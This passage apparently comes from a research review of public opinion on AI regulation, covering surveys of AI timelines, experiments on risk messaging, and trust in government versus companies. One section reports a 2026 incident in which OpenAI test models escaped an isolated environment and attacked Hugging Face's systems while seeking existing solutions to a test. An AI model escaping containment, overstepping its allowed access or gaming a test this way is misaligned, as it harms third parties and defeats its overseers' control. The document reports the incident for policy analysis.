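People can want politicians to intervene without wanting strict rules. When respondents chose specific policies, all three statements slightly increased support for constraints on big technology companies. The optimistic statement did so about as much as the pessimistic one, so reading about the subject may have been enough to raise support. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the differences in policy preferences had disappeared.

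The effect of news about AI may depend on who reads it. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, showed people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work. Support for regulation changed only modestly on average, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI. They may have found it easier to believe. If so, the average understates how much a forecast could affect support among people who believe it.

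None of these experiments varied the arrival date of advanced AI while measuring support for a pause, a licence or a ban.

### When the public expects advanced AI

Surveys get different answers about when advanced AI will arrive depending on the question, from most people saying never to half expecting it within a few years. The table compares surveys from Sweden and the United States.

| Survey | What the question described | Answer |
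|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI), with no definition | Median: 2 years |
| United States, 2023 | "Human-level AI" and "artificial superintelligence", with no definitions | Median for each: 5 years |
| Sweden, 2024 | Computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans | 13% within 10 years, 72% never |
| Sweden, 2024 | Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% within 10 years, 66% never |
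| United States, 2025 | Expert-level AI, after a description | 49% within 2 years |
| United States, 2025 | Superhuman AI, after a description | 49% within 5 years |

The Swedish figures come from *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025), which uses a survey of a random sample of adults with 1,026 completed responses, a response rate of 25%. The 2023 figures come from the AIMS survey, and the 2025 figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which summarises a poll by Bryson Gillette.

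Swedes may be more sceptical than Americans, but differences in question wording probably explain most of the gap. Respondents to the Swedish survey first had to choose whether a development would or would not happen, and only those who said it would then gave a date. A person who thought it fairly unlikely had to answer "will not", which the researchers counted as "never". The question also covered all types of jobs, so anyone who doubted that robots would ever make good plumbers or priests had reason to say no. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that this wording made people more sceptical. They point out that even AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the automation of every occupation.

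The question on superintelligence is even harder to interpret, because it combined arrival with loss of control. Someone who expects superintelligence next year but believes humans will control it would have to answer "will not". The 66% therefore includes an unknown mix of people who doubt that superintelligence will arrive soon and people who doubt that humans would lose control of it.

Bryson Gillette's poll made early dates easier to choose. Before answering, respondents read that several companies were working on such systems and that many AI researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks. People with no fixed view may have based their answer on that description. Respondents could pick "already exists", one of five time ranges, "never" or "not sure", and very few picked "never". They expressed more doubt when the poll asked how development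 would turn out, with 23% saying that superhuman AI would be prevented.

Respondents may also mean something different by "AGI" than researchers do. Researchers generally use the term for AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, which is nearly the same as human-level AI. But the median AIMS respondent expected AGI in two years and human-level AI in five. Without a definition, people may have taken "general" to mean versatile, or in general use, and a chatbot that writes essays and code fits either meaning. The two-year median may therefore be a poor measure of how soon people expected a machine that could take over most human work.

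Public forecasts of AI timelines were also short before ChatGPT. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a pilot for an earlier survey by Zhang and Allan Dafoe, in which the median respondent gave a 44% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2027. The public expected it sooner than AI experts did, yet Americans had mixed views on whether anyone should develop it.

### Expected dates and support in the same survey

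The 2025 poll shows that some people support a pause without expecting superhuman AI soon. Of its respondents, 64% supported an immediate pause and 49% expected superhuman AI within five years. Even if everyone in that 49% supported the pause, another 15% of respondents must have been supporters who expected superhuman AI later, thought it would never come or were unsure. That is at least 23% of the pause's supporters.

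Comparisons between age groups also give little sign that expectations drive caution. In 2023, Elsey and Moss found that older Americans were more doubtful that AI would ever surpass humans, but more supportive of a pause. By autumn 2025, the difference in expectations seemed to have reversed. Bryson Gillette found that 14% of people aged 55 and over thought superhuman AI would be prevented, compared with 28% of younger adults. Older people were still more cautious, although their caution should have changed if expectations were the main reason for it. The two survey questions differ, though, since a person might say that superhuman AI will be prevented because they expect governments to ban it.

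Bryson Gillette asked the same people when they expect superhuman AI to arrive and what they think of a pause, so its data could show directly whether people who expect it sooner are more likely to support a pause. Reverse causation would still be possible, since people who already fear AI may be more inclined to believe it is coming soon.

### Whether worry rose as AI advanced

If expecting powerful AI soon makes people more worried, worry should have risen as the technology improved, and at first it did. In April and June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how much they worried about AI's possible impact on their lives and on society. It asked again in two waves of its Pulse survey, in July to September 2024 and February to April 2025.

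The researchers summarised the change as a "probability of superiority", roughly the chance that a randomly chosen person from the later survey is more worried than one from the earlier survey. 50% means no change. The figure was 59% between April 2023 and early 2025, a modest but reliable rise, but only 51% between mid-2024 and early 2025. Over those months, the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 27% to 29%, and agreement that AI poses severe dangers hardly changed. Most people (56%) still worried only a little or not at all.

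Rethink Priorities suggests that worry may have been levelling off as people became used to AI. A longer series supports this. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited:

| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
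| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points, and found concern no higher than in 2023, although AI had become far more capable. This does not fit well with a simple account in which each advance brings powerful AI closer and makes people more worried. But Pew's question is about AI in daily life, not superintelligence. It also measures the balance between two feelings, so a person who becomes both more worried and more excited may give the same answer as before.

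Other measures have continued to rise. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI grew from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. The share who think AI is developing too fast also seems to have grown, from 49% in the 2023 AIMS survey to 63% in a Pew poll in February 2026, though the questions were not identical. This measure is the most closely related to timelines, but it could rise without any change in people's values, because a person who has always wanted gradual progress will start to say "too fast" when progress accelerates.

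Differences in question wording hide any trend in support for strict regulation itself. In 2023, support for a pause was 51% in Elsey and Moss's survey and 69% in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which asked about a six-month pause. Bryson Gillette's 2025 figure, 64%, falls between the two. In August 2026, Rutgers found that 59% wanted AI strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. This single result cannot show whether support has grown.

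### Why a trend cannot isolate timelines

Even a clear rise in support would not show that shorter timelines caused it. ChatGPT made advanced AI seem closer, but it also gave millions of people their first direct experience of the technology and led to widespread news coverage of cheating, jobs and extinction. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), another paper based on the AIMS survey, reports that people felt more threatened by AI than before and that their timelines had shortened. Shorter timelines may have made people feel more threatened, or ChatGPT may have caused both changes.

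The public's timelines may not have shortened since then. In 2023, the median AIMS respondent thought superintelligence was five years away, in 2028. In 2025, about half of Bryson Gillette's respondents expected superhuman AI within five years, by 2030. The definitions differ, but people may say "about five years" to mean "fairly soon" and keep moving the date back. If so, the expected wait has stayed roughly constant and could not explain a rise in anger or in support for regulation.

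Asking the same questions again would at least show whether expected dates and support move together. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the Sentience Institute ran AIMS again in 2025 with a supplement. If the supplement repeated the 2023 questions on arrival dates and bans, researchers could check whether support grew most in the groups whose timelines shortened most. They would still need to rule out that those groups had also come to see AI as more dangerous.

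## Experiments that change how dangerous AI seems

Perceived risk predicts support for a ban better than trust does, but people who already want a ban may call AI dangerous to justify it. Experiments can rule this out by randomly choosing some people to read a text that gives them a reason to see AI as more dangerous. These texts usually made AI seem riskier. Where researchers reported support for regulation, it tended to rise too, but by much less. No published experiment seems to show how much of the rise came from believing that AI would escape human control.

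### Headlines about extinction

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting data. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All 10,800 participants came from Prolific.

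Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were all about existential threats, another's about present dangers, and the third's about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in style.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. Their readers in the second experiment seemed to think present harms would matter somewhat less, but this result did not recur in the third. Talk of extinction therefore doesn't seem to distract individuals from bias or misinformation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*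 (2026), a review, points out that such talk could still distract institutions when they decide what to fund or regulate.

Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A shift in their ratings may therefore reflect beliefs about what AI could do rather than what they expect it to do. Hoes and Gilardi later added a separate question about what would happen within ten years, but the consistent effect they report is on beliefs about what AI is capable of.

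They also collected data on policy. In the first experiment, participants could support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in the second they gave their views on AI governance. The article reports neither result, because it is about whether existential risk distracts people. The largest set of experiments on fear of catastrophe therefore does not show whether that fear raises support for regulation. The data are public, so another researcher could test this.

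### News about more ordinary harms

A US experiment from May 2024 did produce a result on regulation. The researchers recruited 3,165 people from an online panel, matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI. Another read a matching article on its risks, including serious errors, surveillance, unfeeling robots and students who no longer learn to write. A control group read only a short definition of AI.

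Readers of the risk article rated AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life 0.80 points more negatively than the control group, on a seven-point scale. They rated federal regulation of AI development as more important, but only by 0.21 points. The article on benefits made people 0.40 points more optimistic without reducing support for regulation. This fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that optimists often want rules too.

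The comparison with the control group is weaker because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The final groups contained 877 people who read the risk article, 829 who read the benefits article and 1,330 in the control group. If the groups started out equal in size, about a third of the readers were removed, and those who remained were probably more careful than the control group. Comparing the two groups of readers with each other would avoid this problem.

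An older experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, measured opinions about developing, funding and banning AI. People who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported AI more than those who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of 2,142 Americans good environmental news about AI, gave others bad news, and kept the rest as a control group. The good news was that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. The bad news was that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does.

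Participants rated AI's effect on the environment on a scale from −100 to 100. Texts with good news raised the average rating by 20.5 points, and texts with bad news lowered it by 29.4. When asked what the texts claimed, participants gave average ratings above 70 for good news and below −70 for bad news, which suggests that they understood the texts well but were only partly persuaded.

Bad news raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points, on a scale of the same length, and good news lowered it by 4.2 points. The paper's abstract presents both as findings, but the fall is not statistically significant at the 5% level, and the rise is significant only in a one-sided test, which checks only for a change in the predicted direction. Comparing the two groups of readers directly gives stronger evidence. They differed by 9.7 points, with a margin of error of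 roughly 4.5 points if the groups were about equal in size.

The next table compares the change in support with the change in belief for these texts.

| Text | Change in view of AI's effects | Change in support for regulation | Change in support per point of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article on risks (seven-point scales) | −0.80 | +0.21 | 0.26 |
| Article on benefits (seven-point scales) | +0.40 | Not significant | Not calculated |
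| Bad environmental news (200-point scales) | −29.4 | +5.4 | 0.19 |
| Good environmental news (200-point scales) | +20.5 | −4.2 (not significant) | 0.21 |

In the two experiments, support moved about a fifth to a quarter as far as belief did. These figures do not apply to strict regulation, because one experiment measured support for regulation of any kind and the other measured support for environmental rules. Bullock and colleagues' survey gives some reason to expect a closer link between seeing AI as dangerous and supporting a ban.

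### Fear, hope and two strict policies

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna asked 1,200 Americans about two strict policies: a six-month pause on some AI development and an FDA-style agency to regulate AI. Johanna modelled the wording on Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey.

Participants read one of three articles, except for a control group that read nothing. All three articles described rapidly advancing AI that could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misused it or because it got out of control. The fearful article covered only these risks, the hopeful one also highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

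The fearful article raised perceived risk the most and had the strongest effect on support for a pause. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. But all three articles raised support for the agency. The hopeful one raised it slightly more than the others, though the differences between the three were not significant.

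The fearful article did not raise support for the agency most, which suggests that perceived risk was not the only thing that mattered. Johanna found that people supported the agency more when they thought regulation would work and when they found the article credible, and the hopeful article was rated more credible and left readers more confident that regulation would work. Support for the pause rose with feelings of fear and fell with feelings of hope. Elsey and Moss had similarly found in their survey that fear of catastrophe predicted support for a pause better than support for an agency.

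The evidence for why the articles had these effects is weaker than the evidence that they did. Random assignment determined which article people read, but not how afraid they felt or whether they thought regulation would work, so other differences between people could explain the links between these responses and support for regulation. Each tone also had only one article, so some other feature of the text may have mattered. Johanna, who had funding from Lightspeed Grants, warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

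### Arguments and counterarguments

Explicit arguments for existential risk have changed estimates only slightly. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one argument, then estimated it again. Their first estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

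In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. On average, estimates rose by about 1.3%. When counterarguments appeared below the argument, seven people raised their estimate, 21 lowered it and 12 left it unchanged. A split that uneven between raising and lowering would happen by chance only about once in 80 tries. But the counterarguments appeared in separate polls rather than being shown to a random half of the same sample, so other differences between the polls could have contributed.

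One of the arguments for danger was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts, but it was the third worst at raising estimates. How compelling people find an argument can therefore be a poor guide to whether it changes their minds.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about human affairs getting out of hand, for example because AI speeds everything up or gives people catastrophic tools. The argument for misalignment ranked lower. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents it as the claim that people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, that they will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and that the systems will be competent enough to gain power and achieve their goals. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the ranking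 could easily be different in another poll. The polls also included no question about policy, so even a reliable ranking would not show which argument makes people want strict rules.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. It included 5% as an example of how likely experts think extinction is, and a commenter on the AI Impacts article suggested that people had moved towards that number. Anyone who began at 24% would have lowered their estimate by doing so.

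A longer discussion may have more effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk where Soares argued that superintelligence could cause human extinction and Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 33% raised their estimate of the risk and 7% lowered it. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average rose by only about six points. Among the 15 who had previously heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.

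The survey had no control group, and people who had just listened to a speaker may have felt some pressure to agree. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The survey included no questions about regulation.

Wilson did ask about regulation in a pilot study, after participants had spent about three minutes reading an article explaining superintelligence. Of these participants, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Participants were judging how much their own views had changed, and someone who liked the article could easily report a change that a before-and-after comparison would not find.

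### Why danger is not the same as misalignment

A text about AI's dangers rarely changes only one belief. Brodeur and colleagues gave people bad news about electricity and emissions, which also lowered their ratings of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points. In the US news experiment, the article about AI's risks reduced people's confidence that science solves more problems than it creates.

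Headlines about extinction are likely to affect readers in even more ways. They may frighten people, or suggest that AI is more advanced than readers had realised. They also imply that companies are building something that could kill everyone, which is a good reason to distrust them. Any of these effects could explain a rise in support for a ban.

Suppose an article raises the share of people who expect AI to escape human control by 10 percentage points, raises the share who distrust AI companies by 10 points, and raises support for a ban by 4 points. If *m* is the effect of the first belief on the support of someone who adopts it, and *d* is the effect of the second, then:

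0.10 × *m* + 0.10 × *d* = 0.04

The two effects must add up to 40 points, but the data fit equally well if fear of losing control accounts for all 40 or for none. A manipulation check would only confirm that both beliefs changed. To find *m*, researchers need a second text that changes one belief without changing the other. Suppose an article about broken promises by AI companies raises distrust by the same 10 points, leaves expectations about control unchanged, and raises support by 1 point. Then *d* is 10 points and *m* is 30, so 3 of the 4 points the first article added to support came from fear of losing control. This assumes that the effects of the two beliefs add together and that no third belief changed.

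### A design that would isolate misalignment

Researchers could hold AI's capability fixed and vary only whether people can control it. All participants would read the same prediction of when AI will outperform human experts at nearly every task. A random third would then read that engineers can reliably make such systems pursue only the goals people give them. Another third would read that nobody has found a reliable way to do this, and that the systems could pursue their own goals, resist being switched off and kill millions of people.

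Comparing these two groups would show whether beliefs about how controllable AI is affect support for strict regulation when expected capability and timing stay the same. But the second group would also think AI was more dangerous, and might have reacted the same way to any disaster of that size. The last third of participants would therefore read that AI obeys its users perfectly, but that terrorists could use it to kill just as many people.

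If people who read the text about uncontrollable AI supported a ban more than those who read the one about terrorists, misalignment would matter to them beyond the number of deaths it might cause. If support were the same in both groups, people would be responding to danger regardless of its source, and misalignment could raise support only as one of several ways for AI to be dangerous.

The texts would need to say that careful and careless companies face the same problem, or readers might blame the developer. Researchers should ask about timelines, mood, and trust in companies and in government, to check that the texts did not change these. They should ask separately about a pause, a licence and a ban, since Johanna's results suggest that fear affects support for each differently.

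Such an experiment would need about 4,400 people in each group, or more than 13,000 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in support. Researchers would also have to avoid telling participants as fact that the control problem has been solved. They could ask participants to suppose that it had been, but people may not know how they would respond if it were true.

Johanna's experiment comes closest to this design. Its three articles all described powerful AI but differed in how much hope they gave of avoiding disaster. However, the articles combined misuse with loss of control, and the hopeful one also made regulation seem more effective.

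### Opinion before and after the 2026 incidents

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails and confined them to an isolated environment for a cybersecurity test. The models escaped while looking for existing solutions to the test instead of solving it themselves. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked whether the incident would finally lead to AI safety regulation.

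Published polls show no clear jump in concern after the incident. The share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast was almost the same in AP-NORC's September poll as in Pew Research Center's February poll, although the answer options differed. Opposition to a new local data centre rose from 65% in March to 72% in September in Quinnipiac's polls, but Claims Journal links that backlash to electricity prices. In mid-September, CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but a single poll cannot show whether the incident caused that worry.

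Some attitudes toward AI were already becoming more negative. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. YouGov (2025) found growing concern that AI could end the human race. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, but a yearly survey cannot tie such a change to one event.

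Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, since most surveys capture a single moment. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is among the best baselines. It surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March and a similar number from June 16 to July 19, ending two days before OpenAI's disclosure. Repeating the questions soon after the disclosure would show whether opinion changed faster than it had in the spring.

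Even a sudden jump would not isolate the effect of belief in misalignment, because the incident gave people reason to revise all four beliefs in this debate. They could conclude that AI escapes human control, that OpenAI was careless, that very capable AI has already arrived, or that the government failed to oversee it. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the real lesson is that companies' self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes, not that AI went rogue. A reader persuaded by this might trust companies less without worrying more about misalignment. Many people may have drawn no conclusion. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update*, wrote in early August that the public still had little basis for an informed opinion because details were still coming out.

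In late July, the research firm Engagious told conservative and liberal focus group participants that the heads of AI companies had warned of catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard about. Catastrophic risks then seemed much more plausible to participants. The firm also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to the two versions at random.

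Participants in the July groups had already supported all six policies that Engagious presented, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The attack made the danger more believable, but support for those policies did not depend on believing in it. The six included government testing, incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. They did not include a pause or ban, and fear of catastrophe may matter more to support for those measures.

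## Evidence on trust in regulators and companies

Most Americans lack confidence that their government will regulate AI well, yet most also think it has regulated too little. Their distrust may still affect which rules they want and who they want to enforce them, but there is little evidence for this. When people have to choose between government and companies, they usually choose government. In a large experiment across seven countries, however, this preference was slight and did not appear in every country.

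### How many people trust government and companies

According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 67% of US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026.

Americans expressed more trust in March 2025, when Pew Research Center asked whether they trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively. In that survey, 44% had at least some trust and 47% had little or none. But in 2024, when Pew asked the same question as in 2026, 62% already had little or no confidence, so the 2025 result does not show that trust collapsed within a year. People may be more willing to trust their country than their government.

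Americans are less likely than people in most other countries to trust their own country to regulate AI. In *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report that a median of 55% across 25 countries had at least some trust, ranging from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. People in other countries trust the United States to regulate AI even less than Americans do. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

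In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. The gap was 35 points in Greece. As in the surveys behind the regressions, people who distrusted regulators tended to worry more about AI, which gives them a separate reason to want strict rules.

### Trust follows the party in power

American distrust of government on AI has switched parties, as Pew Research Center's figures show:

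| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Joe Biden was president during the 2024 survey and Donald Trump during the 2026 one. Poushter and colleagues found the same tendency abroad, where supporters of the governing party were more trusting in most of the countries they studied. Answers about trust in regulators therefore partly reflect views of the current government. Views of companies have also become partisan, although the overall share of people who distrust them stayed at 59%.

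Party leaders may be shaping these opinions. Axios (2026) reported in May that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI in the past year, and suggested that Trump's enthusiasm was reassuring his party. But 40% of Democrats expected AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans, which could make Democrats more negative regardless of what Trump said.

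*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of Germany and the United States, found that supporters of the German Greens and the US Democrats favored all four kinds of AI moderation it covered, including measures for safety and against bias, more than other voters did. The researchers think voters take cues from their parties. But voters also choose parties that share their values, which could produce the same pattern without any cues. A survey experiment that randomly attributed the same AI rule to either Democrats or Republicans would separate these explanations.

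Two questions in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll come close to such a comparison, but without random assignment. One described a formal safety review for advanced models that "White House officials" were considering, and 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported it. The other, which did not mention the White House, asked respondents to choose between light-touch oversight and a similar review, likened to the one for new drugs. The review was chosen by 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans.

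Support was 12 points lower among Democrats and 2 points higher among Republicans when the question mentioned the White House. The questions also had different formats, but that alone would probably have moved both parties in the same direction. The 14-point difference between these shifts is only just outside the margin of error of about 13 points, and the comparison with drugs may simply appeal more to Democrats, who already supported an FDA-style agency more than Republicans did in 2023.

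### Wanting rules from a government people doubt

An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in February and March 2026 found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while only 8% thought it had done too much. Pew's survey from the same period found that 67% distrusted the government's ability to regulate AI. If both figures describe the same public, at least 32% of adults distrust the government's ability to regulate AI but want it to do more.

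In those surveys, Democrats had less confidence in the government than Republicans did but more often wanted it to act. Among Democrats, 74% lacked confidence and 77% said "too little", so at least 51% must have held both views. Among Republicans, the figures were 61% and 53%, so the minimum overlap was 14%.

One explanation is that people lose confidence in the government because it has done so little to regulate AI. Pew asked about people's confidence that the government would regulate AI "effectively", so its figure combines people who doubt that the government is willing to regulate with people who doubt that it is competent to. Wanting regulation can itself lead people to doubt the government's willingness.

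### An experiment on who should write the rules

Lundgren and Tallberg tested preferences about regulators with a conjoint experiment in the seven-country survey that also produced their regression results. They showed each respondent nine pairs of proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

- the aim was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation
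- either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules
- the rules would apply either nationally or internationally

For example, a respondent might compare a national safety rule from government with an international innovation rule from technology firms. For each pair, respondents chose the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7. Before each field, they read a short text describing one benefit and one set of concerns, so that neither safety nor innovation would seem more concrete.

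The researchers report the results as marginal means. A feature's marginal mean is the share of proposals containing it that respondents chose, averaged over every combination of the other features. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair, so a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%.

Safety proposals scored about 56% and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of roughly 12 points. Proposals for rules written by government scored just over 51%, and those for rules written by firms just under 49%, a gap of 3 points. International rules scored higher than national ones by the same margin. The aim of the rules therefore mattered about four times as much as who wrote them.

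These gaps understate how often one feature beat the other directly, because in three-sevenths of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. Dividing each gap by the remaining four-sevenths gives about 22 points for safety over innovation and 5 points for government over firms. When the two proposals differed, people picked safety about 61% of the time, but government only 52.5%.

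Even that slight preference for government seems to have formed partly during the survey. It was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third fields respondents saw than in the first, which implies they had almost no preference at the start. People may have had no view on who should write AI rules until they had considered several examples.

The ratings also suggest that few people care strongly who writes the rules. Replacing government with technology firms lowered the average rating by only 0.07 on the seven-point scale. The least popular combination, national innovation rules written by firms, averaged about 4.5, above the neutral point of 4.

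### Where people do not prefer government

The results vary a good deal between countries. The table gives the percentage-point gap in each feature's chance of being chosen. A negative figure means people tended to prefer the alternative.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3 (not significant) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
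| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0 (not significant) | 1.6 (not significant) | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (not significant) | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (not significant) |

Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg link the results in Brazil and South Africa to research showing that people favour alternatives to the state where it is poorly equipped to govern complex technology. But in both countries people leaned towards firms only on AI in the workplace, so the result may have more to do with who they think should run workplaces.

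These differences seem to depend on how much people trust government compared with companies, not just on how much they trust government, though seven countries are too few to establish this. In Pew's 2025 survey, Indians had the most trust of any public in their own country's ability to regulate AI, and about two-thirds or more of South Africans trusted theirs. Yet neither public clearly preferred government to firms. A likely reason is that both trust technology companies considerably more than government, according to Lundgren and Tallberg's data. Americans preferred government even though they trusted their country much less.

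Across all seven countries, people had no clear preference about who should regulate AI at work, but favoured government by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 points for warfare. Governments are the main users of AI in policing and warfare, so people who chose government for these fields are very unlikely to have wanted a regulator independent of the user. They may have felt that government should keep control of public duties.

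Americans overall show no preference between national and international rules, but the parties probably disagree. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reports that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently.

### Who cares most about the choice of regulator

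People who saw AI as a risk favoured safety over innovation much more strongly than people who saw it as an opportunity. So did those who found its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly. Perceived risk made much less difference to whether people wanted government or firms to write the rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that people on the left would prefer government over firms more strongly than people on the right, but found only a modest difference. Social position made a larger difference. They compared 1,632 people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The first group's preference for government was 8.6 points stronger, and its preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker. People who knew more about AI also favoured government more.

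Respondents with above-average confidence in their government preferred government rules more strongly than other respondents did, and those with above-average confidence in technology companies preferred them less strongly. But even the respondents who trusted companies had a slight preference for government rules, so distrust of companies cannot be the only reason for preferring them. The researchers made several of these comparisons and had not planned them in advance, which makes it more likely that one of the results arose by chance.

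The experiment measured who people want to regulate AI, but not how strict they want the rules to be. A government safety rule could be a ban, a licence or a duty to file a report, and respondents had to imagine which. Someone who chose safety and government every time might still oppose all strict regulation.

### Government standards or company standards

Americans chose government by a much wider margin when the AI Policy Institute described the alternative in detail. In its June 2026 poll, 62% preferred government-led safety standards for advanced AI and 24% preferred company-led ones. Excluding the 14% who were unsure, the split was about 72% to 28%, compared with 52.5% to 47.5% among Americans in the conjoint experiment. Democrats chose government by 67% to 23% and Republicans by 61% to 25%.

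Inattention explains little of the difference. About 43% of Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents failed the attention check. Even if all of them had chosen proposals at random, the others would have preferred government by only about 54% to 46%.

The wording is a better explanation. In the conjoint experiment, the company option was described only as "technology firms", next to two other features that people had to consider. In the poll, companies would write their own standards and also judge whether they were meeting them. The question included the argument that companies understand the technology best, but the conflict of interest was obvious. Many people may accept rules that companies help to write but still object to companies judging their own compliance.

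That distinction also appears in a Gallup poll. Americans were about equally happy for the government or companies acting together to write the rules, but only 16% thought each company should create its own. 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release.

### Whom Americans would trust to run powerful AI

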